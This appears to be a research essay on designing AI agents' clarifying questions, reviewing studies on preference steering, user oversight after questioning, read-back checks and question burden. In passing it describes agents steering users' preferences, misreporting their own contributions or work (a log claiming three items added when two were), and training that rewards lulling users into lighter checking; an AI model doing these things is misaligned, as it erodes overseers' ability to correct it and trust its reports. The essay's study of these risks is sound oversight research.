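A log of who suggested what is more reliable than the user's memory. In an experiment reported in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the idea had come from the chatbot and the person had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. A drop that large would take someone from being right 19 times in 20 to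 being right about half the time. People were also overconfident about their memories. A log would be most useful when a manager puts the agent's suggestion into their own words, which closely resembles the case where people wrote sentences about the chatbot's ideas.

### What limiting influence can still mean

Read strictly, the definition would stop a corrigible agent from offering anything, because the agent must not try to shape the directions it receives. That would be a strange result when the manager has asked for the choices. It makes more sense to let the agent help the manager form an answer, but forbid it from pushing a particular one. Slovic cites a similar recommendation for surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. If a survey helps create people's values, its designers should think of themselves as architects who build those values by a careful method,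 not as archaeologists who uncover them.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard preventing all influence as implausible and propose to limit it instead. One of their limits compares the user's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline:

Δ(*t*) = *d*( E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ] )

Here θₜ is the user's preferences at time *t*, π is the system's behavior, π₀ is the baseline and *d* is a distance measure. The gap must stay under a cap at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay under a total limit. For a clarifying question, the baseline might be a fixed page that describes every option at the same length. The distance *D* between the answers that two interfaces produce could serve as a rough measure of the gap.

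Kanwal and Tran also want users to endorse the outcome according to the preferences they end up with. That can't be enough by itself, because Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, would endorse his own conversion to conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, which is easier to apply to someone who has no preference yet. All of this is theory, and the paper doesn't settle what the baseline should be or how large the limits should be.

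An agent's designer can vary the examples, keep explanations even-handed, record what the agent introduced, and give the user a chance to revise. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but mostly to see whether it helps people form or express a preference, not whether it limits the agent's influence on which preference they form.

**Varied examples.** To learn what counts as a duplicate, the agent should show the user pairs of records that range from almost identical to barely similar. The interface can draw pairs at random from each part of that range, so the agent can't choose only those that suit its plan. Kim and colleagues found that simulated users made less progress when the options were too alike or when the assistant varied things that should have stayed fixed, such as the standard structure of an article. The examples should therefore differ only on the point that is still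 open. They should also be rough, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to move away from a polished result once they had seen it. *DimSteer* (2026) describes another approach, in which writers see qualities such as warmth or directness as controls they can inspect. This avoids presenting one finished version, though the software still decides which qualities to show.

None of this shows that varied examples reduce steering. To test that directly, researchers could randomly assign managers to see either mostly near-identical pairs or mostly loose matches, then ask them to define a duplicate. If their definitions followed the examples they saw, the examples would be shaping the preference. A third group, shown an even spread of pairs, would reveal how managers define a duplicate when the examples don't favor either kind.

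An agent can help a user who is undecided by giving the same kinds of facts about every option without recommending one. For example, if a manager is deciding whether to keep customers' old numbers, the agent might say, "If I keep the old numbers, past invoices will still find the customer, but some customers will have two numbers. If I drop them, each customer will have one number, but someone will have to update the invoices." Most managers would probably keep the old numbers, but the explanation would still be fair, because the facts can favour one option.

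In the sweater study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the explanations, and the 75% figure measures how often people could answer afterwards, not whether the explanations favoured an answer. In CoShop, the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of example items with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue. For GPT-4.1 mini, this raised the rate at which shoppers got the target from 36% to 46%. But these shoppers were simulated, and few real people would read dozens of facts about a sweater.

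Doctors face the same difficulty. According to Slovic, the philosopher MacLean argued that if patients form their preferences while a doctor informs them, the doctor helps create those preferences and should do so consciously but without dominating the patient. MacLean had no simple rules for this, but thought it would take more back-and-forth than the usual consent procedure. An agent could at least invite questions about an option before asking the manager to choose.

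The interface should automatically record what the agent introduced, because the agent may misreport its own part and the manager may misremember it. The record needs to include the agent's examples and explanations as well as its options, since a preference could have come from any of them. Zindulka and colleagues show why people need such a record, but they didn't test one. It wouldn't reduce the agent's influence on the first answer, but it might help the manager reconsider later by showing that the rule about phone numbers began as one of the agent's three suggestions.

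Users may need a chance to revise their answers, because preferences that people form during a decision may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked students to rate features of a job, such as a short commute or a private office, and then to choose between two offers. By the time they chose, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they were choosing. A week later, the ratings had returned to roughly where they began. In a second experiment, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

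This suggests that "Are you sure?" is least useful right after a choice, when the chosen option temporarily looks better than it did before. An agent could ask again after a break, or when it has results to show. But the students only rated the features again and never repeated the choice. In the first experiment, the researchers also told them before the final ratings that both employers had moved away, and people who have to live with a decision may hold on to it for longer.

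The agent can make revision easier by treating a newly formed preference as provisional. It could merge 20 customers' duplicate records under the manager's new rule, show the results, and wait for approval before changing the other records. This would give the manager the kind of feedback that eventually removed the reversals in the betting experiments. Ram and colleagues found that almost no systems distinguish a tentative wish from a firm one, so most would treat "list the conflicts, I suppose" and "merge the duplicates" as equally settled. A "try this first" button would let the manager mark a preference as tentative.

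## Do people check the agent's work less after answering its questions?

Letting the manager revise an answer after seeing some results helps only if the manager examines those results carefully. The agent's questions may make that less likely. A manager who has just answered two sensible questions could easily assume that the agent has understood the job, and then skim its work.

### An experiment with planted faults

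*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant in three scenarios involving everyday decisions, such as renting a flat, buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half got the assistant's response straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions in each scenario.

Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a personal preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but people could install it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked only about preferences, and only for two of the three parts. Its response then followed the person's answers.

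Each participant read three responses, two of which broke one requirement each. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read a paragraph recommending that they do so, but with a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the fault without outside knowledge because the requirements stayed on the left of the screen while they read. They either accepted the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request.

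| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| All responses accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses where the person's request named the fault | 38% | 30% |
| Faulty responses where the person later reported noticing the fault | 50% | 40% |

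The groups differed statistically significantly in review time and acceptance, but not in naming or noticing the fault. They also didn't differ significantly in how often they opened the assistant's sources, how much they trusted it, how useful they found its responses, or how mentally demanding they found evaluating them.

Whether the assistant had asked about the topic containing the fault made a clearer difference. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the fault was on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was on another topic. They named 23% of the faults on topics they had been asked about and 37% of the others. The researchers rotated the faults so that each one appeared in both conditions, so the gap can't come from some faults being easier to see. People who answered no questions named 38% of the faults, so the questions seem to have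 done little harm to people's checking on other topics.

Participants accepted both correct and faulty responses more often when the agent asked questions, but they did not get worse at telling the two apart. Without questions, they accepted correct responses 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones, and with questions the gap was 24 points.

Some of that readiness was justified. Without questions, the assistant chose at random between fitting the lock and paying for a visit, so its response often didn't suit the person. When the assistant asked first, requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of responses to 11%. Taste also affects the figures for faulty responses, since a person could reject one as a matter of taste without seeing the fault. The share of faults that people named avoids this problem, but its fall from 38% to 30% could be due to chance.

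At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had only suspected a problem had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Participants gave these answers after the explanation, so the answers may not be accurate. But if many people have vague doubts that they don't act on, a button marked "I'm not sure about this part" might get more people to report them than a box that asks for a written request.

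### Why being asked might put people at ease

Zheng and colleagues explain the results partly through conversational grounding, the process by which people establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. If a shop assistant asks whether a customer wants the lock fitted, and then confirms the answer by saying, "Right, you'll do it yourself," both will treat the question of who fits the lock as settled, but they still won't have established whether the bracket will arrive in time.

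Participants' ratings fit this account. On a seven-point scale, people who had answered questions gave the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check its work (5.1 against 5.7) and thought they had fewer requirements to keep track of. General trust was about the same in both groups, so the people who had answered questions seem to have felt that this particular job was being taken care of, rather than that the assistant was more reliable overall. In a related result, people agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026).

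Tailoring may also have made people check less closely, because a paragraph that follows the reader's own choice looks well considered. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked, because everyone who answered questions also got a tailored response. Researchers could separate the two by surveying another group's tastes a week earlier, then giving that group tailored responses without asking anything more. People who answered questions may also have read faster partly because they had already thought about the options.

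The setting was also fairly different from an agent's normal work. Participants sent a request whose wording and requirements the researchers had chosen, and the lock would not affect them afterward. A manager who has typed "Don't remove anyone" may check more carefully that the agent followed that requirement. Every question also had exactly two options, each with an advantage and a drawback.

Zheng and colleagues didn't compare any of the four designs for reducing an agent's influence. An open question, or an instruction that users write themselves, might keep the requirements in users' minds, or it might make them feel so well understood that they check the agent's work even less.

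### Correction uses the same channel

The manager's answer to a question and a later "No, that's wrong" are both part of the control channel. An agent can therefore ask a neutral question, receive an honest answer, and still weaken the manager's control if the exchange makes the manager less likely to correct it later. The distance *D* would not detect this effect, because it compares only people's answers.

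Suppose the agent asks what to do when phone numbers differ, and the manager says to keep both. The agent merges the records and keeps both numbers, but also removes 12 customers who have no phone number. A manager who glances at the phone numbers will see that the agent followed the instruction, and may not look for missing customers.

Training could encourage this even if nobody intends it. In the experiment, questions raised satisfaction and acceptance and cut requests for changes from 54% of responses to 40%. A developer who rewarded an agent for any of these results would also reward it for asking questions, whether or not they improved the work.

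The result also weakens one test of whether a question steered the user, which is to show them the finished work and ask if it is what they meant. People who have answered questions may say yes more readily, so interfaces that ask more would score better. An evaluator could allow for this by planting faults in some of the work, as Zheng and colleagues did, and comparing how many faults users find with each interface.

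Agents should still ask questions. The researchers made two in three responses faulty in both groups, but in real use, questions should prevent some faults. If an agent that asks nothing gets 40 jobs in 100 wrong and users accept 39% of those, they accept about 16 bad results. If asking raises the acceptance rate to 52%, users accept the same number when the agent gets 30 jobs wrong. Asking therefore reduces the number of bad results accepted if it prevents more than a quarter of the faults, and a good question about an instruction as vague as "clean up" could probably do that. This is only a rough guide, because the acceptance rates might differ when faults are rarer.

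### Reading the instruction back

One possible countermeasure is for the agent to restate the whole instruction before it starts, including the parts it didn't ask about. The restatement would quote the manager's words and mark the agent's additions:

- **Manager:** "Merge the duplicate customers from the old system and correct their addresses. Don't remove anyone."
- **Manager, answering a question:** "If the phone numbers differ, keep both."
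- **Added by the agent:** Treat two records with the same email address as one customer.

There seems to be no direct test of this format after clarifying questions. The closest established practice is in aviation, where pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* quotes the American rule that the controller must make sure the read-back is correct. Here, the agent corresponds to the pilot and the manager to the controller.

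*An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American facilities. About 1% of read-backs contained an error, and controllers failed to notice or correct 40% of those. Reading back exposed mistakes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but managers have less practice than trained controllers and would probably miss more of them.

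Pilots also made more errors when instructions were longer. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) recommends that controllers cover no more than three topics in one message. A pilot has to remember what the controller said, but an agent has the text in front of it. The manager still has to read the agent's restatement, which is a good reason to keep it short.

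*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes how hospitals have borrowed the practice for urgent test results that staff report by telephone. At one hospital, the laboratory asked whoever took the call to repeat the details, and found 51 errors in 472 calls. Most were wrong folder numbers, which are easy to check because the caller has the right number in front of them. Read-back is much less useful when the original instruction was wrong or left something out.

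Doctors and nurses use a similar method called teach-back, in which patients explain what they have heard in their own words and the clinician corrects any misunderstanding. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a recent meta-analysis of studies with adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge. It also found that patients became more confident in managing their health and followed advice better, but the certainty of the evidence was low or very low.

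*Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* also reports that junior doctors in one study believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. This is another reason to build steps like teach-back into an agent's software.

### Will the manager notice a wrong restatement?

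A restatement can be wrong, and people often don't notice when someone misreports their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants didn't report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected.

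Those participants had read two unfamiliar texts and couldn't look back at their original choice. A manager knows more about the records and can compare the restatement with the saved instruction, so the 91% figure doesn't apply to managers. The finding is still another reason to quote the manager's saved words instead of paraphrasing them.

Voters face a similar task when a machine prints a summary of their choices. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two public libraries, with machines that changed one choice on every printout. Of the 91 people who received no special help, 40% looked at the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. A sign asking people to check made no measurable difference, and a spoken prompt after printing raised the reporting rate only to about 14%.

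The best result came from a group of 21 people who had a written list of candidates to vote for. Before they handed in the ballot, a poll worker asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection, and 18 reported the error. Another 13 people had the same list but heard only that the paper was the official record, and five of them reported it.

Two later experiments help explain the difference. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020), most of the 108 participants didn't examine their printout, but 76% of those who did caught a change. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (Kortum, Byrne and colleagues, 2022), everyone had to compare the printout with their written list, and participants made four mistakes across 1,440 contests.

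The saved instruction could serve the same purpose as the voters' list if the interface put it beside the restatement and asked the manager to confirm each line. But comparing two names is easier than working out what a rule will do. The manager could check every word of "Treat two records with the same email address as one customer" without realizing that the rule will merge the records of a married couple who share an email address.

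### Comparing each requirement with the result

Even a correct restatement can't show what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the request was clear but the response was faulty. The manager therefore needs to check again when the work is finished, for example with a list that sets each requirement beside the result.

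| Requirement | What the database shows |
|---|---|
| "Merge the duplicate customers" | 900 records became 430, with links to ten random examples |
| "If the phone numbers differ, keep both" | 61 customers have two numbers |
| "Don't remove anyone" | 12 customers no longer appear, with their names |

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a related interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions made by an agent that searches the web. The 12 participants found errors faster with it than with the agent's usual step-by-step record, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives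 no reason to assume that listing requirements will help users catch more errors.

The information the interface shows beside each requirement probably matters. In an earlier study in the same paper, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items as added to a food order, when the basket held only two. A "Requirement met" column would repeat this problem, because it would show only the agent's assessment of its own work. The interface should get the figures directly from the database.

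Research on AI answers to questions about documents has similar findings. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that passages from the source and an AI's explanations both helped people check answers more efficiently, but the passages made people rely less on the AI's answers, while the explanations made people rely more on them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of similar research, concludes that the more reliable cues are those that make checking easier. For example, a list of 12 missing customers is easier to check than a link to the whole database.

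Telling people to check carefully may not be enough if they don't know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about as confident on tasks where they were bad at finding defects as on tasks where they were good at it.

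A more pointed question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions before they judged the draft, which reduced overreliance without adding to their mental load. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but that worked less well. An agent's interface could ask, "What does this rule assume about two customers who share an email address?" instead of "Does this look right?"

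Zheng and colleagues also suggest that the system run extra checks on the topics it asked about, since users are likely to examine those least. For the customer records, a separate program could look for missing customers and hold back the merge until the manager has seen their names. Nobody has tested whether this would make up for the lost scrutiny. A program can also check only written requirements.

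## What does each design cost the user, and when is the cost worth paying?

The safeguards described so far all take up the user's time, and a user who tires of them may click through everything or turn the questions off. Researchers usually measure this burden by how long people take, how many words they read or type, how mentally demanding they say the task was, and how many questions they leave unanswered. A design can do well on one measure and badly on another.

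*ProCompNav* (2026) describes a robot that searches a simulated home for one particular object, such as a cabinet, and questions the user about it. In an online test, 20 people looked at a picture of the object and answered open questions by typing and yes-or-no questions by pressing a button. They took a median of 9.25 seconds to type an answer and 2.69 seconds to press a button, and all 20 preferred the buttons. The comparison was a little unfair, because each person answered 27 open questions and only 13 yes-or-no ones. Most typed answers were also three words or fewer, so typing them was much less work than describing a job to a coding agent.

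Buttons save time, but a mistaken click does more damage than a mistake in an open answer. In simulation, reversing a fifth of the answers lowered the robot's success rate from 23.7% to 17.1% with yes-or-no questions. With open questions, the rate started lower, at 17.5%, but fell only to 16.9%, because each answer contained other details that were still correct. The simulated user wrote whole paragraphs, so real people's one-word answers would give less protection against mistakes.

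A slower way of giving feedback can feel like less work. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) tested ways for people to tell an assistive robot what they prefer. Giving feedback in their own words, spoken or typed, took people about two minutes longer than filling in a questionnaire, but they rated it less mentally and physically demanding.

### GATE: weighing effort against mistakes

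Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, expressed the trade-off between effort and mistakes as a single quantity to minimize:

E[ α · C(*s*) + β · A(*f*, *f̂*(*s*)) ]

Here *s* is what the user tells the system, and C measures the effort of producing it, such as the number of words typed. The user's decisions are *f*, the model's predictions of them are *f̂*(*s*), and A measures how far the two disagree. The weights α and β set how much effort is justified to avoid a given amount of disagreement, and E is the average over users. Li and colleagues didn't have to choose the weights, because they gave every method the same five minutes and compared the predictions.

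An approach called GATE, for "generative active task elicitation", was tested with 388 people on three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Some people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others replied to GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up example cases for them to judge. Everyone then judged a fresh set of cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgements.

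Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although for the loaf of bread the sample was too small to rule out chance. People generally found GPT-4's questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less. But people typed their replies, instead of choosing from fixed options as they do with closed questions in coding agents. When GPT-4 asked one person about articles on politics, they answered that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles, which they couldn't have said with a pair of buttons.

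Written paragraphs also had gaps that people noticed only later. People who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered that to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One person wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A manager who writes an instruction for an agent might discover such a gap only when the job is finished.

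### Could GATE have detected a change in people's views?

Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to GPT-4 changed people's judgements. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after writing a paragraph with the share who said yes after any of the three kinds of GPT-4 conversation. The two shares were generally close, and the researchers concluded that the conversations hadn't shifted preferences.

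The groups were too small to support that conclusion. For the articles, 30 people had written a paragraph and 92 had talked to GPT-4. If half of each group would say yes to a particular article, chance alone would make the two percentages differ by about eight points on average. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true shift on that article only if the shift were at least about 29 points. Comparing single methods would involve two groups of 20 to 30 people, and the shift would then have to be at least 36 to 44 points. Detecting a 10-point shift would take about 390 people in each group, which is roughly how many took part in the whole study.

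Looking at many cases together could reveal a smaller shift, but only if most people shifted in the same direction. If GPT-4's questions made people keener on articles about yoga and less keen on articles about politics, the changes would look like noise around an average of zero. Combining the three kinds of conversation could also hide a shift that only one of them caused. And since GPT-4 had no reason to favour any answer, even a much larger study would be weak evidence about an agent that does have a reason.

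A bigger experiment did find a difference in people's judgements. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe a feed of posts they would like to see on the social network Bluesky. Each person then produced a second description, half of them in an interview with a language model and half by writing it themselves after reading a list of points to consider, such as the feed's purpose and what to leave out. Software built a feed from each description, and people rated 20 posts from each feed.

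Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred their second feed and 29% their first. Of those who wrote both descriptions, 33% preferred the second and 28% the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interview took longer, but the two groups rated mental demand and effort similarly. The writers felt slightly more hurried and frustrated, and some said they had struggled to think of anything to add. These results are discouraging for designs that give users a list of topics and leave the writing to them.

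Despite its advantage, the interview gave the model more influence, because the model put examples in its questions and wrote the final description. One sports fan, asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could include some hype, typed only "factual". The resulting description told the software to avoid opinion, hype and banter that had no clear factual update, which the fan may well have wanted but had not spelled out.

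People who had been through the interview also gave lower ratings to posts from their first feed, which they had described before the interview. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.36 times as great among people who hadn't been interviewed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by getting them to think harder about what they wanted. A simpler explanation may be that the first feed looked worse by comparison, since everyone saw their two feeds side by side and the interview tended to produce a better second feed. Showing some people only their first feed would have distinguished between the two explanations.

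### What "Choose, Don't Label" tested

The best recent result for multiple choice comes from programming. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works out which of many possible programs a user wants. For example, it asks whether a table with several rows for the same user should produce one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Older tools show the user a particular input and ask for the correct output, which can mean typing out a whole table.

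Eighteen computer science students tried both kinds of question. They answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1% of the others. They also answered the multiple-choice questions slightly faster, averaging 48.2 seconds per question compared with 55.9, but the time difference was statistically significant only for tasks with tables.

The experiment doesn't show how multiple choice compares with an open question, because nobody answered one. Its setup also removed the main danger of a list. The researchers told the students what each program was meant to do, so a student only had to recognize a goal they had been given. The researchers also ensured that the intended program was among the candidates, and the tool wrote its options so that every candidate matched exactly one. An agent that has misunderstood "clean up" can't guarantee that its options include what the user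 wants. The result is still useful for details that an open answer leaves unsettled. A manager who has already asked for duplicates to be merged will probably find it easier to choose "keep both numbers" than to type out what a merged record should look like.

### How many questions will people answer?

People will answer a lot of questions if each one is quick. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people searching for a product answered a median of seven questions, at about five seconds each, and most stopped only when they had found it. In *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020), 21 crowd workers answered a median of 12 questions per item, and 71.4% said they were willing to answer 10 to 20.

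People stop answering questions sooner when the answers take more thought. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, people described pictures for an image generator and could stop whenever they liked. They answered a median of three out of 15 possible questions, even though the researchers had offered a bonus for good results. That is probably a better guide for coding agents than the shopping figures.

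The same experiment shows that the number of questions can be a misleading measure of the user's effort. The researchers trained one assistant to recover missing details, and people gave it an average of 2.81 answers per picture, compared with 4.90 for the untrained version. The resulting pictures were closer to the originals, and each round was about a minute and a half shorter. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so people read and typed more in total. Developers who reward an agent only for asking fewer questions may therefore make its questions longer.

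An interruption also demands more of the user than the time it takes to answer. A manager who switches to another task while the agent works has to stop, remember what the job was, reply and find their place again. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research that measured the burden of this recovery. Grouping questions might reduce it. In a second test in *ProCompNav*, 14 of 20 people preferred getting three questions together after a long wait to getting them one at a time.

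Agents that don't ask can create more work for the user later. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted them in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, with corrections, rejections or reports that something had failed. Many of those turns must have been about ordinary bugs, which no question would have prevented, and the figures don't separate these from misunderstandings.

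### When does an open question pay for itself?

Suppose it takes the manager 40 seconds longer to answer an open question and then choose among options than to go straight to the options, and that a wrong instruction wastes 30 minutes. The extra time is worth spending if

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of a wrong instruction, *L* is the time a wrong instruction wastes and *c* is the extra time. Since 40 seconds is 2.2% of 30 minutes, the open question pays for itself if it cuts the chance of error by more than 2.2 percentage points. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes.

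| Time lost to a wrong instruction | Reduction in errors needed to justify 40 seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33 percentage points |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 points |
| 30 minutes | 2.2 points |
| 8 hours | 0.14 points |
| 100 hours | 0.011 points, or one job in 9,000 |

The 40 seconds is an assumption. For a 30-minute mistake, the threshold would be about 0.4 percentage points using the gap of under seven seconds in the robot test, and 6.7 points using the two minutes in the assistive-robot study. Some people will also skip the question, as many do in online surveys. If 18% skipped it after spending 40 seconds on it, the question would have to cut errors by 2.7 points among those who answered.

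Nobody seems to have measured how much an open question reduces errors for coding agents, but Pew's survey of voters allows a rough estimate. An open question helps most when the agent's list leaves out what the user wants. In the survey, about four in five of the people whose answer was missing seem to have picked something from the list anyway. If managers did the same, and an open question prevented all of those errors, it would be worth asking if the list left out the right answer more than 2.8% of the time. Managers have more to lose than survey respondents, so perhaps only half would settle for a wrong option. The list would then have to leave out the right answer more than 4.4% of the time, which still seems quite likely for a request as vague as "clean up the old customer records".

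Several research groups have given agents a more general version of this rule. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the agent ask question *q* only if

Σ_*y* P(*y* | *q*) · V(*b_y*) − V(*b*) > *c*

Here *b* stands for the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(*b*) is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. For each possible answer *y*, the agent works out what it would then believe, *b_y*, and how well it could do. The left side is therefore the expected improvement from asking. In tests that included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing an illness, worth 10, the rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which the agent asks only when it estimates that asking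 has a higher value than acting at once.

These rules are sensible, but the agent applies them using its own beliefs, so an overconfident agent will skip questions it needs to ask. If it is 98% sure that the manager wants records deleted, it will calculate that an answer can save at most 2% of 30 minutes, or 36 seconds, and it won't spend 40 seconds on a question. If it is right only 80% of the time, a reliable answer would save six minutes on average.

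The calculation also favours closed questions. Dong and colleagues allow only multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, because the agent has to simulate every possible answer to work out what a question is worth. Much of an open question's value comes from answers the agent hasn't thought of, which the calculation leaves out. A developer who wants agents to ask open questions will have to estimate that value from real users' answers or require an open question when the stakes are high.

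### The four designs compared

| Design | Burden | Who bears it | Evidence that it limits steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question first | Seconds to a few minutes, and more unanswered questions | The user, especially one who is on a phone or finds writing hard | Strong evidence from surveys that lists change answers, but no direct test with agents |
| Random order | No extra time, but some people pick whatever comes first | Users who don't read the whole list | Strong evidence that order matters, though usually only a little in short lists |
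| Separate, labelled recommendation | A few more sentences, and a second decision when the agent disagrees | The user, mainly when the agent disagrees | Weak for labels, better for removing defaults |
| User writes the interpretation | The most typing, and often several rounds | The user, especially one who hasn't decided | Good evidence that suggestions affect what people write, but no test of the whole design |

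A mistake may harm someone other than the user. If the agent deletes the wrong customers, the manager loses some time, but a customer may lose a record they needed. A manager in a hurry will tend to count only their own 40 seconds and lost half hour. The developer should include losses to other people in *L* when deciding which requests need a question.

### One procedure for small and large decisions

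The designs can work together if the agent uses the expensive parts only when a mistake would be costly.

1. The agent looks up what it can, then checks whether the possible readings would lead to different results. If they wouldn't, it goes ahead.
2. The interface checks the planned actions against the developer's list of irreversible ones. If everything is reversible and a mistake would be cheap, the agent acts on its best guess and tells the user what it assumed.
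3. Otherwise, the agent asks one open question, and the interface saves the answer.
4. For anything still unclear, the interface shows options in random order, with the same kinds of facts about each and nothing selected.
5. If the agent's recommendation differs from the user's choice, the interface shows it, labelled, and lets the user reconsider.
6. Before anything irreversible happens, the user writes the final instruction, and the interface lists exactly what will change.

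Researchers have already built versions of the first step. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent writes programs for alternative answers to a question and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) scores agents on this skill using planning problems for which a solver can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision.

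Suppose the manager types, "Send me a list of our old customers for tomorrow's meeting." "Old" could mean customers from the old system or customers who have stopped buying. A wrong list would waste only about two minutes of the manager's time, so an open question would have to cut the chance of error by 33 percentage points to be worth asking. The agent can skip the question and put both lists on separate sheets of one file. If there were too many readings for that, it could choose one and write at the top, "I took 'old' to mean customers from the old system."

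That note is a kind of default, because the agent's reading stands unless the manager objects. One small default does little harm, but an agent that always chose the quickest reading could influence hundreds of results, each too minor to justify a question. To catch this, the interface could pick one low-stakes request in 20 at random and ask an open question anyway. If each question took 40 seconds to answer, this would take users an average of two seconds per low-stakes request. The developer would learn how often the agent's guesses were wrong and whether they leaned in one direction, and could use the results to correct the agent's confidence.

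Now suppose the manager types, "Delete the customers we no longer need," and the company has no backup. Deletion is on the developer's list, so the agent asks, "Which customers do you no longer need?" The manager replies, "The test accounts, and everyone who asked us to erase their data."

The agent finds that nine of the people who asked for erasure have unpaid invoices. The interface shows this and offers three options: delete their records now, keep the records until they pay, or list the nine for the manager to check. To prevent accidental deletions, it randomly picks one of the two reversible options to appear first. The manager chooses to keep the records until they pay, then reads that the agent recommended checking the list because two of the invoices looked like mistakes, and agrees to check it.

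Finally, the manager writes, "Delete the test accounts and the people who asked for erasure, but not the nine with unpaid invoices. Send me those names." The interface shows the name of every customer it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. The whole procedure might take five minutes. If a wrong deletion would take 100 hours to fix, the procedure is worth using even if it prevents only one wrong deletion in every 1,200 uses.

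### Where the designs conflict

People seem to prefer getting their questions together, but the agent can't write good options until it has read the answers to its open questions. It can limit the interruptions to two by asking all its open questions in one message and offering all the remaining choices in another. Even so, the deletion request needed five responses from the manager, including the final confirmation, two more than the median in the picture experiment. The agent should therefore ask first about anything that could cause irreversible harm, and delete nothing if the manager stops replying.

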